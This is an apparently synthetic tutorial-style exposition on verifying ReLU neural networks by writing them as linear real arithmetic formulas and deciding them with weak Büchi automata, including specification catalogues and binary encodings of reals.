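# Deciding properties of ReLU neural networks with Büchi automata

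## ReLU networks, linear arithmetic and automata on infinite words

Verifying a neural network means proving that a stated property holds for every possible input, or finding an input for which it fails. For networks whose only nonlinear operation is the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), a large and widely used class, many such questions are decidable, meaning that there are algorithms that always stop and give the right answer. One of these algorithms uses Büchi automata, which are finite machines that read infinite strings of symbols. It writes real numbers as strings of binary digits, builds an automaton that accepts exactly the strings describing a violation of the property, and checks whether the automaton accepts any string.

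### ReLU networks

A feed-forward network is a sequence of layers in which the output of each layer is the input of the next. A layer with m inputs and n outputs consists of an n × m matrix A of weights, a vector b of n biases and an activation function f, and it maps an input vector x to f(Ax + b). Each neuron in the layer computes one of the n outputs, using one row of A and the corresponding entry of b. In a ReLU network, f is either ReLU, applied to each entry of Ax + b separately, or the identity, which is mostly used in the last layer.

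The weights and biases must be rational numbers, because an algorithm's input must be finite and a rational number can be written as a pair of integers. This is no restriction in practice, since every finite floating-point weight is rational. The definition also assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, whereas actual chips round. Convolutional networks with ReLU activations fit the definition if the missing connections are given weight 0. Softmax, the exponential function that turns a classifier's final scores into probabilities, does not fit. But it preserves the order of the scores, so one can omit it and compare the scores directly to find the predicted label.

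Bollig's *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), a set of lecture notes, has a small example with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. The neurons compute

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂)
- h₃ = ReLU(−x₂)

and the output is h₁ + h₂ − h₃. Since h₂ − h₃ is always x₂, the output is max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. The network computes the maximum function exactly, and a line of algebra proves it.

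Another network has the same shape but different weights, such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.03, of the kind that training might produce. Bollig reports that it outputs 3.049 on the input (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). In these three cases it looks like a slightly noisy maximum function, with an error below 0.25. On (−10, −10), however, all three neurons output 0, so the network outputs only its final bias of 0.07, which is off by more than 10. The same happens on (−1000, −1000), where the output is still 0.07.

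### Why testing cannot settle the matter

That example largely shows why tests are not enough. A test can refute a claim about all inputs, and testing is often a good way to do so, but no finite number of passed tests can prove the claim, because the inputs are real vectors and infinitely many lie between any two that have been tested. A computer can store only finitely many inputs, but there are still too many to test. For example, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, a number with 1,889 digits.

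A proof needs a precise statement to prove, and for many tasks the obvious statement is out of reach. Nobody can write down in mathematics when a picture shows a dog, and as Bollig remarks, anyone who could would probably not need the network. What one can write down are properties that a good classifier ought to have whatever its task:

- **Robustness.** For every input x in a given set and every x′ within distance ε of x, the network assigns x and x′ the same label.
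- **Fairness.** Any two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features, such as gender, get the same decision.
- **Equivalence.** Two networks assign the same label to every input in a given set, so that the smaller can safely replace the larger.

All of these properties apply to every real input in some region, and two of them compare pairs of inputs. None of them guarantees correct labels; for example, a network that labels every picture as a cat is perfectly robust.

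### Linear real arithmetic

To hand such a property to an algorithm one needs a formal language for it. Linear real arithmetic (LRA) is a small one. Its variables stand for real numbers, and its grammar has two parts, one for terms t and one for formulas φ:

```
t ::= a·x  |  b  |  t + t
φ ::= t ≤ t  |  ¬φ  |  φ ∨ φ  |  ∃x. φ
```

Here a and b are rational constants, x is a variable, ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∃x means "there exists a real number x such that". ∀x. φ ("for all x, φ") is short for ¬∃x. ¬φ, and ∧ ("and"), ⇒ ("implies"), = and < are similar abbreviations. The language is called "linear" because it lets us multiply a variable by a constant, as in 0.5·x, but not by another variable.

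A variable is free in a formula if no quantifier (∃ or ∀) governs it. The formula x ≤ 0.2·y has two free variables, and it is true for some choices of x and y and false for others. It is *satisfiable*, meaning that at least one choice makes it true. A formula without free variables is a *sentence*, and a sentence is simply true or false. This one is true:

∀x. ∀y. (x < y ⇒ ∃z. (x < z ∧ z < y))

Between any two different real numbers lies a third, for instance their midpoint. Dropping the condition x < y gives a false sentence:

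∀x. ∀y. ∃z. (x < z ∧ z < y)

With x = 1 and y = 0, no z is both above 1 and below 0.

The true sentence depends on its variables ranging over the reals. Mixed arithmetic adds one predicate, "x is an integer", to linear real arithmetic. Using it to restrict all three variables to integers makes the sentence false, because no integer lies between 0 and 1. Networks with real inputs do not need this predicate, but the automata can handle it with little extra work, and much of the theory deals with the mixed case.

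This language can express ReLU because y = ReLU(z) is a choice between two linear cases: z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. A whole ReLU network can therefore be written as a formula, and verifying the network means deciding whether a formula of LRA is true or satisfiable, which cannot be done by trying out real numbers.

### Finite automata and infinite words

A finite automaton has finitely many states, one of which is the initial state, and transitions between states, each labelled with a letter from a finite alphabet. It starts in the initial state and reads a word letter by letter, following a transition labelled with each letter. It accepts a finite word if it ends in one of its designated accepting states.

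Encoding real numbers in binary requires infinite words, because a binary expansion may never end. One third is 0.010101…, and the expansions of most reals have no repeating pattern. An *infinite word* is an endless sequence of letters. A *run* of the automaton on an infinite word is an infinite sequence of states that starts in the initial state and follows a transition for each letter in turn. Since such a run has no last state, acceptance needs another rule. Under the *Büchi* condition, a run is accepting if it visits accepting states infinitely often, and the automaton accepts a word if at least one run on it is accepting.

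The standard first example has the alphabet {0, 1} and two states, q₀ and q₁. From either state, the letter 0 leads to q₀ and the letter 1 leads to q₁. The automaton starts in q₀, and only q₁ is accepting, so it accepts exactly the words with infinitely many 1s. It accepts 010101… because the run enters q₁ at every second letter. It rejects 111000…, where all the remaining letters are 0, because the run visits q₁ three times and then stays in q₀.

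A *co-Büchi* automaton has the same parts as a Büchi automaton, but a run is accepting if it visits the marked states only finitely often. Interpreted as a co-Büchi automaton, with q₁ still the marked state, the same two-state diagram accepts exactly the words with finitely many 1s.

The example is *deterministic* because each state has exactly one transition for each letter, so each word has exactly one run. A *nondeterministic* automaton may have several transitions, or none, for the same state and letter, and it accepts a word if at least one run is accepting. For finite words, every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent, though the two may differ in size. But nondeterministic Büchi automata can recognise some languages that deterministic ones cannot. The usual example is the set of infinite words with finitely many 1s.

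A nondeterministic Büchi automaton for this set needs two states. It starts in p, where it can stay on either letter or move to q on a 0. In q, which is accepting, it can read only 0s. A word has an accepting run exactly when it has finitely many 1s, since the run must move to q after the last 1.

No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts the same set. Suppose one did. It accepts 000…, so it reaches an accepting state after some number of 0s. If it then reads a 1 followed by only 0s, the word still has a single 1, so the automaton must reach an accepting state again after enough 0s. Inserting another 1 each time this happens produces a word with infinitely many 1s. The run on this word visits accepting states infinitely often, so the automaton accepts a word it should reject.

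The logic needs both existential quantifiers and negation, but existential quantifiers produce nondeterministic automata, and negation is easy only for deterministic ones. A nondeterministic automaton can have both accepting and rejecting runs on the same word, so swapping its accepting and rejecting states does not always give the opposite answer. General methods for negating Büchi automata exist, but they are hard to implement well.

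### Weak automata

Linear arithmetic avoids most of this trouble because its automata are weak. A *strongly connected component* is a maximal set of states in which every state can reach every other. A run that leaves a component can never return, and there are only finitely many components, so every infinite run eventually stays in one of them. A Büchi automaton is *weak* if the states of each component are either all accepting or all non-accepting. Whether a run is accepting then depends only on the component it stays in.

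The automaton for infinitely many 1s is not weak. Its states q₀ and q₁ can reach each other, so they form one component, and only one of them is accepting. The automaton with p and q is weak because no transition leads from q back to p, so each state is its own component. An automaton that is both weak and deterministic can accept the words containing at least one 1. It remains in a non-accepting state while it reads 0s, moves to an accepting state at the first 1, and stays there.

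In a weak automaton, a run that visits accepting states infinitely often eventually stays in an accepting component and visits no more non-accepting states. One can therefore read the automaton as a Büchi automaton or, by marking the non-accepting states instead, as a co-Büchi automaton, without changing the words it accepts. Boigelot, Jodogne and Wolper proved in *An Effective Decision Procedure for Linear Arithmetic with Integer and Real Variables* that weak deterministic automata are enough for every formula of mixed arithmetic, which makes negation manageable.

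### The procedure in outline

The method first expresses the network and the negation of the desired property as one formula of linear real arithmetic, whose solutions are the counterexamples. It then turns the formula into an automaton over infinite words with several *tracks*, one per variable. Each track represents a real number in binary, and the automaton reads one digit from every track at each step. Comparisons and sums have small automata, and each logical operator corresponds to an operation on automata: union for "or", complementation for "not", and deletion of a track for "there exists". The resulting automaton accepts exactly the words that encode solutions. The final step, the emptiness test, searches for a cycle that passes through an accepting state and can be reached from the initial state. If there is no such cycle, the property holds for all real inputs. Otherwise, the path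 to the cycle and the cycle itself encode an input that violates the property. As Bollig notes, the test takes time linear in the number of states and transitions, so the computing resources the method needs depend on how large the automaton has become by then.

### History

The idea of deciding arithmetic with automata is much older than its use on networks. J. Richard Büchi introduced his automata around 1960 to decide certain logical theories of the natural numbers, and he noticed that automata could also decide Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the integers with addition and order. Finite words suffice for this theory because an integer has finitely many digits. The work stayed mostly theoretical for decades. Alfred Tarski had already shown in 1948, without automata, that real arithmetic is decidable even when variables can be multiplied, so automata were never the only way to decide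 linear arithmetic over the reals.

In the second half of the 1990s several groups proposed automata as a practical way to handle Presburger formulas, and in 1997 Boigelot and co-workers extended the representation to the reals. Their *real vector automaton* is a Büchi automaton that reads tuples of real numbers digit by digit and accepts either every encoding of a tuple or none. This gave a decision procedure for mixed arithmetic in theory, but it was hard to implement because complementing general Büchi automata is computationally demanding and delicate. Boigelot and colleagues found it suspicious that reals were so much harder than integers to handle with automata, yet easier to handle with other methods. They looked for a special structure in the automata that arise from arithmetic, and the structure they found was weakness. They published a first version of the result in 2001 and built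 the simplified procedure into LASH, their toolset for automata that represent infinite sets.

Two decades later Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann, Florian Bruse and Martin Lange applied this machinery to neural networks (first posted in 2022, revised in 2023). They showed that a weak Büchi automaton can capture the input-output behaviour of a ReLU network exactly. They used such automata to address questions of robustness and interpretation, for example to find a smallest set of input features that by itself fixes the network's output. Three of them reported a first implementation in *On Challenges and Opportunities in the Translation of Deep Neural Networks* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2023), for numbers with finitely many binary digits and very small networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. Their construction builds the automaton directly from the network, neuron by neuron. Bollig's notes from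 April 2026 use the same building blocks but first express the network in linear real arithmetic, so that one proof covers every property expressible in the logic.

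## Writing a network and its specification as one formula

Linear real arithmetic has no symbol for a network, so Bollig adds one. *Neural network logic* (NNL) is linear real arithmetic with one more kind of atomic formula,

N(x₁, …, xₘ) = (y₁, …, yₙ)

where N is a particular network with m inputs and n outputs. The formula is true when N maps the values of the x variables to the values of the y variables. A specification in NNL can mention several networks, or the same one several times. The new atoms make specifications readable but add no power when N is a ReLU network, because a formula of linear real arithmetic can then replace each of them.

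### From neurons to a formula

Take a ReLU neuron with inputs x₁, …, xₘ, weights a₁, …, aₘ and bias b. Its output is y exactly when this formula is true:

```
∃z. ( z = b + a₁·x₁ + … + aₘ·xₘ
      ∧ ( (z ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0) ∨ (z > 0 ∧ y = z) ) )
```

The variable z stands for the weighted sum, and the second line means y = ReLU(z). The formula for a neuron with identity activation is just the equation y = b + a₁·x₁ + … + aₘ·xₘ. The formula for a layer is the conjunction of the formulas for its neurons.

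Joining two layers requires names for the values that pass between them. Let φ₁(x, z) be the formula for the first layer and φ₂(z, y) the formula for the second, where x, y and z now stand for whole tuples of variables. The two layers together map x to y exactly when

∃z. (φ₁(x, z) ∧ φ₂(z, y))

Adding the layers one at a time gives a formula φ_N(x, y) for the whole network. The inputs determine the values of the quantified variables, layer by layer. To translate a specification, one replaces every atom N(x) = y with φ_N(x, y). *Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Steegmans and Van den Bussche, 2024) uses the same substitution for a logic with a function symbol F in place of the network atom. In that logic, one must first introduce variables for the outputs, so that F(x) < F(x′) becomes y < y′, where y = F(x) and y′ = F(x′).

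The translation requires the weights to be fixed numbers. Suppose we want to know whether a memory fault that slightly changes some of the weights could make the network produce an unsafe output. The weights are then variables too, and each neuron multiplies one variable by another, which linear arithmetic does not allow. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that variable weights make verification itself harder, even for networks without any ReLU, where all the usual problems are easy.

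### The maximum network

For the network that computes max(x₁, x₂) as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), the translation gives the following formula φ_N(x₁, x₂, y). To save space, the formula uses the weighted sums directly in the comparisons, without a variable z for each.

```
∃h₁, h₂, h₃.
  ( (x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 ∧ h₁ = 0) ∨ (x₁ − x₂ > 0 ∧ h₁ = x₁ − x₂) )
∧ ( (x₂ ≤ 0 ∧ h₂ = 0)      ∨ (x₂ > 0 ∧ h₂ = x₂) )
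∧ ( (−x₂ ≤ 0 ∧ h₃ = 0)     ∨ (−x₂ > 0 ∧ h₃ = −x₂) )
∧ y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃
```

The specification is

∀x₁, x₂, y. (N(x₁, x₂) = y ⇒ y = max(x₁, x₂))

where y = max(x₁, x₂) is short for (y = x₁ ∨ y = x₂) ∧ x₁ ≤ y ∧ x₂ ≤ y. It is true exactly when its negation is false, and the negation is an existential sentence:

∃x₁, x₂, y. (φ_N(x₁, x₂, y) ∧ ¬(y = max(x₁, x₂)))

Any x₁, x₂ and y that satisfy the part in brackets are a counterexample. This formula is small enough to check by hand. Each of the three neurons has two cases, so there are eight combinations:

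| Second and third neuron | Requires | y if x₁ ≤ x₂ | y if x₁ > x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₂ = x₂, h₃ = 0 | x₂ > 0 | x₂ | x₁ |
| h₂ = 0, h₃ = −x₂ | x₂ < 0 | x₂ | x₁ |
| h₂ = 0, h₃ = 0 | x₂ = 0 | x₂ | x₁ |
| h₂ = x₂, h₃ = −x₂ | x₂ > 0 and x₂ < 0 | impossible | impossible |

Two combinations are contradictory and in the other six y is the maximum, so no counterexample exists.

The noisy version of the maximum network, with weights such as 0.33 and −0.1, has a formula of the same shape with different constants. It fails the exact specification, but a fairer one might allow an error of 0.25:

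∀x₁, x₂, y, m. (N(x₁, x₂) = y ∧ m = max(x₁, x₂) ⇒ m − 0.25 ≤ y ∧ y ≤ m + 0.25)

Its negation is also satisfiable, for example by x₁ = x₂ = m = −10 and y = 0.07.

### Why the formula stays short

φ_N contains each weight and each bias once, along with a fixed number of other symbols per neuron and per connection. Its length therefore grows in proportion to the size of the network, apart from the space that variable names take up. Wurm obtains a formula of linear size without any quantifiers, by leaving the values of all the neurons as free variables.

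This is less obvious than it looks, because the function itself can be very complicated. A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, with one linear expression for each region of inputs on which the same neurons are active. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, note that a single layer of m ReLU neurons can divide its input space into as many as 2ᵐ regions, or on the order of mᵈ if the number d of inputs is fixed. Deep networks can have exponentially many pieces even with a single input. Consider

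t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

Between 0 and 1 this function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it has two linear pieces there. Applying t to its own output gives two peaks and four pieces, and each further application doubles the number of pieces. Twenty applications need 40 ReLU neurons and produce 1,048,576 pieces. A formula that listed the pieces would have more than a million cases, whereas φ_N has 40 choices, each between two cases.

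The formula avoids the blow-up by stating each choice separately, instead of listing every combination of choices, and by naming each intermediate value once. Without the names, the formula would have to repeat each neuron's expression wherever the next layer uses it. With 100 neurons per layer, a single neuron in the fourth layer would then contain a million first-layer expressions. A short formula can still be hard to decide, because it contains the combinations implicitly, and satisfiability is NP-complete even for formulas with only existential quantifiers.

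A network with more layers can also be better for our purposes. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proves that any function computed by a ReLU network can be computed exactly by one with only two hidden layers, and that the new weights can be rational if the original ones are. This disproved a widely held conjecture that computing the maximum of n numbers requires about log₂ n hidden layers, the depth of a knockout tournament of pairwise maxima. The tournament is still the better network for us. For eight numbers, it has three hidden layers and 21 ReLU neurons, whereas the more explicit of the paper's two constructions starts from a sum with 8! · 2⁶ = 2,580,480 terms. Smaller two-layer networks may exist, but the theorem limits only the depth. Using fewer layers would not simplify the formula's quantifier pattern either, since all the quantifiers in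 φ_N are already existential.

### A catalogue of specifications

In the following formulas, x and y are tuples, φ_R(x) is a formula that defines a region R of inputs, and ⋀ is a conjunction over all values of an index. The set argmax(y) contains the classes with the highest score in y, so it has more than one element if there is a tie.

**Local robustness.** Sälzer, Alsmann and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying And Interpreting Neural Networks using Finite Automata*, fix an input r, a distance d and a class h. They require class h to have strictly the highest score for every input whose Manhattan distance from r, the sum of the differences |xᵢ − rᵢ|, is at most d. One can write this as

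```
∀x, y, u. ( N(x) = y
            ∧ ⋀ᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ ≤ uᵢ ∧ rᵢ − xᵢ ≤ uᵢ)
            ∧ u₁ + … + uₘ ≤ d
            ⇒ ⋀ⱼ≠ₕ yⱼ < yₕ )
```

Each uᵢ is an upper bound on |xᵢ − rᵢ|, and bounds with a sum of at most d exist exactly when x is within distance d of r. Without these extra variables, the formula would need one inequality for every combination of signs, or 2⁷⁸⁴ for an image of 28 × 28 pixels. Measuring distance by the largest single difference is even simpler, since it only requires −d ≤ xᵢ − rᵢ ≤ d for every i. Euclidean distance cannot be expressed because it involves squares.

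Bollig's version replaces the fixed input r with a region R and requires argmax(N(x)) = argmax(N(x′)) for every x in R and every x′ within distance ε of x. If R is connected and the network assigns two different labels within it, the property fails for every ε > 0, because R contains arbitrarily close inputs with different labels. The property is more useful when R is a finite set, such as the training images.

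**Equivalence of two networks on R.**

∀x, y, y′. (N₁(x) = y ∧ N₂(x) = y′ ∧ φ_R(x) ⇒ argmax(y) = argmax(y′))

For networks that predict numbers instead of classes, y = y′ can replace the last equation.

**Independence from sensitive features.** Let K be the set of features that the decision may depend on.

```
∀x, x′, y, y′. ( N(x) = y ∧ N(x′) = y′ ∧ φ_R(x) ∧ φ_R(x′)
                 ∧ ⋀ᵢ∈ₖ xᵢ = x′ᵢ
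                 ⇒ argmax(y) = argmax(y′) )
```

The formula contains the network twice, once for each applicant. A network can satisfy the formula and still depend on ethnicity indirectly, for example by using a postcode that is in K and correlated with ethnicity. Fixing x′ to one particular input and requiring equal outputs instead of equal labels gives the property that Sälzer and colleagues use to explain a network's decisions.

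**Injectivity.** Different inputs always give different outputs:

∀x, x′, y. (N(x) = y ∧ N(x′) = y ⇒ x = x′)

Injectivity matters for applications that need to recover the input from the output. The maximum network is not injective, because it outputs 1 on both (1, 0) and (0, 1).

**Surjectivity.** Every possible output occurs for some input:

∀y. ∃x. N(x) = y

The maximum network is surjective because it maps (y, y) to y.

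### Quantifier patterns

All these properties except surjectivity need only universal quantifiers at the front, so each is the negation of an existential sentence. Counterexamples to surjectivity therefore have a different form from counterexamples to the other properties.

| Property | Pattern | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Computes the maximum | ∀ | an input with a wrong output |
| Local robustness | ∀ | an input near r where h does not win |
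| Equivalence | ∀ | an input with two different labels |
| Independence from sensitive features | ∀ | two inputs |
| Injectivity | ∀ | two inputs with the same output |
| Surjectivity | ∀∃ | an output that no input produces |

Checking a proposed counterexample to any of the first five properties requires running the network only once or twice. A proposed counterexample to surjectivity is an output y, and checking it means proving that N(x) ≠ y for every real input x, which is itself a verification problem.

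There is a possible snag in this classification. φ_N contains existential quantifiers for the hidden values, and negating an existential quantifier produces a universal one. An existential specification that contains ¬(N(x) = y) might thus acquire an alternation that nobody intended. Bollig avoids this by translating the negated atom as

∃y′. (φ_N(x, y′) ∧ (y′₁ ≠ y₁ ∨ … ∨ y′ₙ ≠ yₙ))

This is correct because a network has exactly one output for each input, so "the output is not y" and "there is an output, and it differs from y" mean the same thing. For the same reason, one can remove the quantifier alternation from a pattern such as ∀x. ∃y. (N(x) = y ∧ …) by rewriting it as ∀x, y. (N(x) = y ⇒ …).

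Such rewriting does not remove the alternation in surjectivity, but a theorem sometimes can. Froese and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden ReLU layer and a single output is surjective exactly when, after all biases are set to 0, it has a positive output for some input and a negative output for another. Without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so one positive and one negative output are enough to reach every real number. This condition is purely existential. The maximum network meets it, with N(1, 0) = 1 and N(−1, −1) = −1. The noisy version does not, because its output is a sum of three ReLU values with positive weights plus a bias of 0.07, so it never falls below 0.07. For two or more outputs, Froese and colleagues found no such way to remove the alternation and suspected that it is unavoidable.

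Alternations also arise in practical questions. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody plants in a network through its training data, and a trigger is a pattern that activates it. Wurm expresses the search for a backdoor as an ∃∀ question: is there a trigger such that every input carrying it gets the attacker's label? Another example is the search for the smallest change that would get a rejected loan application accepted. For a network with one output, a threshold of 0.9 and a rejected applicant a, the formula is

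N(x) ≥ 0.9 ∧ ∀x′. (N(x′) ≥ 0.9 ⇒ dist(x, a) ≤ dist(x′, a))

where N(x) abbreviates the output variable and dist is the Manhattan distance. Finding a suitable x means solving an ∃∀ problem. Grohe and colleagues give this formula with > 0.9 instead of ≥ 0.9, but then it has no solution. The network's output is continuous, so from any accepted x one can move slightly closer to a and still be above 0.9.

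The languages of existing verifiers can mostly express only existential properties. In VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification queries, a query consists of assertions without quantifiers, and the verifier checks whether some input satisfies them all. The first version assumed a single network with one input and one output, so users had to merge two networks into one before they could compare them. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) added queries over several networks, or several copies of one. This format can express injectivity and independence from sensitive features directly, but it has no direct way to express surjectivity.

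### Specifications that are long themselves

The translation of a network is short, but some of the abbreviations above are not. Bollig defines argmax(y) = argmax(y′) as a disjunction over all subsets K of the classes, with each disjunct requiring both argmax sets to be K. That gives 1,024 disjuncts for ten classes and about 10³⁰¹ for a thousand. A shorter definition compares the two sets class by class:

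⋀ᵢ ( ⋀ⱼ yⱼ ≤ yᵢ ⇔ ⋀ⱼ y′ⱼ ≤ y′ᵢ )

In words, class i has the highest score in y exactly when it has the highest score in y′. The length is now quadratic in the number of classes.

Permutation invariance means that the order of the inputs makes no difference, as when a network predicts an election result from the ages of a group of voters. Bollig's formula for it contains one network atom for each ordering of the m inputs, which makes 3,628,800 for m = 10. Here too there is a shortcut. Every ordering is the result of repeatedly swapping the first two inputs and moving the first input to the end. If neither operation ever changes the output, no ordering does, so three network atoms are enough:

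```
∀x, y. ( N(x₁, x₂, …, xₘ) = y
         ⇒ N(x₂, x₁, x₃, …, xₘ) = y ∧ N(x₂, …, xₘ, x₁) = y )
```

Sorting has the same problem, since the outputs must be a reordering of the inputs and the formula lists all m! of them. One can instead build a ReLU network that sorts by repeatedly taking the minimum and maximum of two neighbours, and require the given network to be equivalent to it. For ten inputs this takes 45 comparisons. These formulas are therefore long because of how they are written, not because of the properties they express, so it is worth looking for a shorter form before building any automata.

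### What the integer predicate adds

The integer predicate of mixed arithmetic, written Int(x) here, is useful when the inputs are really integers, for example pixels with brightness levels from 0 to 255. A proof for all real inputs covers the integers as well, but a real counterexample may not be a possible image. For an extreme case, take the network ReLU(t(x)) with the function t from above. It outputs 0 on every integer and 1 on ½, so

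∀x. (Int(x) ⇒ N(x) = 0)

is true, while the same sentence without Int(x) is false. For pixels one could do without the predicate by listing the 256 allowed values. But linear real arithmetic cannot define the set of all integers, because the sets of numbers that it can define are always finite unions of intervals and single points.

With Int one can also describe rounding. The integer nearest to x, with halves rounded up, is the only k that satisfies

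Int(k) ∧ k − ½ ≤ x ∧ x < k + ½

Many systems round halves to the nearest even number instead. A formula can express this too, since k is even exactly when ∃j. (Int(j) ∧ k = 2·j).

Rounding is what one needs for *quantised* networks, which store values as small integers to save memory and time. In a typical scheme, an 8-bit integer q from 0 to 255 represents the value s·q, where s is a fixed scale. After computing a weighted sum z, a neuron rounds z/s to an integer k and cuts off anything outside the range. Its formula is

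```
∃k. ( Int(k) ∧ k − ½ ≤ z/s ∧ z/s < k + ½
      ∧ ( (k ≤ 0 ∧ q = 0) ∨ (0 < k ∧ k < 255 ∧ q = k)
          ∨ (k ≥ 255 ∧ q = 255) ) )
```

For example, if s = 0.1 and z = 0.237, then k and q are both 2 and the neuron outputs 0.2. Dividing by s is multiplication by a constant, so the formula remains linear, and cutting off at 0 implements the ReLU. The rest of the translation is unchanged.

Floating-point numbers are harder to handle because the gaps between them grow with their size. A 32-bit format has finitely many exponents, so a formula can treat each one as a separate case and round to a multiple of the corresponding power of two. This takes over 250 cases per rounding step, and a chip may round after every multiplication and addition. Most verifiers leave rounding out. Roy and colleagues point out that many of them treat the network as a function on the reals, so their verdicts may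 be wrong for the network as it runs. VNN-LIB 2.0 therefore requires users to declare the number type, and choosing "real" explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding.

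## Encoding real numbers and integers as infinite words

Deciding a formula such as φ_N with an automaton requires an encoding of real numbers as infinite words. Two encodings are common, and they differ mainly in how they represent negative numbers.

### Sign and magnitude

Sälzer and colleagues and Bollig write numbers in binary with an explicit sign, using the alphabet {0, 1, •, +, −}. A word consists of a sign s, finitely many integer digits, a point and endlessly many fraction digits:

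s uₙ₋₁ … u₁ u₀ • v₁ v₂ v₃ …

Its value is

±(uₙ₋₁·2ⁿ⁻¹ + … + u₁·2 + u₀ + v₁/2 + v₂/4 + v₃/8 + …)

where s determines the sign. For example, +110•1000… is 4 + 2 + ½ = 6.5, and −10•11000… is −2.75. The integer part may be empty, so +•1000… is ½.

This encoding is easy to read, and negating a number changes only one letter. Arithmetic and comparison are more awkward because they depend on the signs. Adding −2.75 and 1.5 requires subtracting the smaller magnitude from the larger, and the smaller of two negative numbers is the one with the larger magnitude. Bollig avoids subtraction by rewriting x₃ = x₁ − x₂ as x₁ = x₂ + x₃. A sum of n terms has 2ⁿ combinations of signs, so it is simpler to break long sums into additions of two numbers.

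### Complement

Boigelot and colleagues use the complement method, which is also how computers usually store negative integers. It works in any base r ≥ 2. The letters are the digits 0 to r − 1 and a separator ⋆, with no sign letter. A negative number x with p integer digits is written as the digits of rᵖ + x. In binary with p = 3, −2.75 becomes 8 − 2.75 = 5.25, which is 101⋆01000…. In decimal with p = 2, it becomes 97⋆25000….

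The length p can vary, but the integer part of x must be at least −rᵖ⁻¹ and less than rᵖ⁻¹. The first digit is then always 0 for a non-negative integer part and r − 1 for a negative one, so it serves as the sign. Eisinger and Klaedtke (2008), in *Don’t care words with an application to the automata-based approach*, give an explicit decoding formula. For binary words aₚ₋₁ … a₀ ⋆ c₁ c₂ … it is

−aₚ₋₁·2ᵖ⁻¹ + aₚ₋₂·2ᵖ⁻² + … + a₀ + c₁/2 + c₂/4 + …

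The first digit counts negatively and all the others count as usual. For 101⋆01000… this gives −4 + 1 + ¼ = −2.75.

With this encoding, the same rules apply to positive and negative numbers. Adding 101⋆01 (−2.75) and 001⋆10 (1.5) column by column gives 110⋆11, which is −4 + 2 + ¾ = −1.25, the correct sum. Comparison also works the same way for both signs, because among numbers with the same first digit, the one whose remaining digits have the larger value is always larger. In *Symbolic methods and automata*, Boigelot can therefore build the automaton for a linear equation in one pass, without separate cases for different signs.

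Negating a number in binary only requires swapping all 0s and 1s. This works because the original word and the swapped one add up to 11…1⋆111…, which encodes −1 + 1 = 0. With finite words, one must also add 1 in the last place, but this step isn't needed here because an infinite word has no last place.

### Several numbers in one word

For a formula with k free variables, each letter of the combined word is a column with one symbol from each of the k tracks. The radix points must be in the same column so that digits with the same place value line up. This is always possible because shorter integer parts can be padded, with 0s after the sign in the sign-and-magnitude encoding or by repeating the first digit in the complement encoding.

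Sälzer and colleagues have this example with two tracks:

```
track 1:   −  0 1 1 0 1  •  0 1 1 1 1 1 …
track 2:   +  1 0 1 0 0  •  1 0 1 0 1 0 …
```

Track 1 has the integer part 8 + 4 + 1 = 13, after one padding zero, and the fraction ¼ + ⅛ + … = ½, so it encodes −13.5. Track 2 encodes 16 + 4 = 20 plus ½ + ⅛ + 1/32 + … = ⅔. In the complement encoding, the same pair is

```
track 1:   1 1 0 0 1 0  ⋆  1 0 0 0 0 0 …
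track 2:   0 1 0 1 0 0  ⋆  1 0 1 0 1 0 …
```

Most words over the column alphabet are nonsense, such as words with two points or with a point on only one track. Call a word *well-formed* if it begins with a column of signs, continues with finitely many columns of digits and one column of points, and then has only columns of digits. An automaton with three states recognises these words, whatever the number of tracks:

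| State | Column | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | signs only | integer part |
| integer part | digits only | integer part |
| integer part | points only | fraction part |
| fraction part | digits only | fraction part |

Only the fraction state is accepting. A word without a point stays in the integer state forever, so the automaton rejects it, and any other error leads to a column with no transition. The automaton is deterministic and weak, since each state is its own component. For the complement encoding, the digits 0 and r − 1 replace the signs in the first row.

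This small automaton is needed whenever a formula contains a negation. An automaton for φ rejects all words that do not encode numbers, so the automaton for ¬φ must accept only the *well-formed* words that the automaton for φ rejects.

### Numbers with more than one encoding

Every well-formed word has exactly one value, but the reverse is not true. In sign and magnitude there are three reasons why a number can have several encodings:

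- **Leading zeros.** +110•1000… and +0110•1000… are both 6.5. This gives every number infinitely many encodings.
- **Two signs for zero.** +0•000… and −0•000… are both 0.
- **Two endings.** +0•1000… and +0•0111… are both ½, because ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½. It is the binary version of 0.999… = 1.

In the complement encoding, repetitions of the first digit replace leading zeros. Zero still has two forms, 0⋆000… and 1⋆111…, but the second is now just another encoding that ends in 1s. Boigelot, Brusten and Degbomont (2010), in *Implicit Real Vector Automata*, call encodings *dual* if they have the same value and their integer parts have the same length.

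| Number | Sign and magnitude | Complement, base 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0•000…, −0•000… | 0⋆000…, 1⋆111… |
| ½ | +0•1000…, +0•0111… | 0⋆1000…, 0⋆0111… |
| −½ | −0•1000…, −0•0111… | 1⋆1000…, 1⋆0111… |
| 12 | +1100•000…, +1011•111… | 01100⋆000…, 01011⋆111… |
| ⅓ | +0•010101… | 0⋆010101… |

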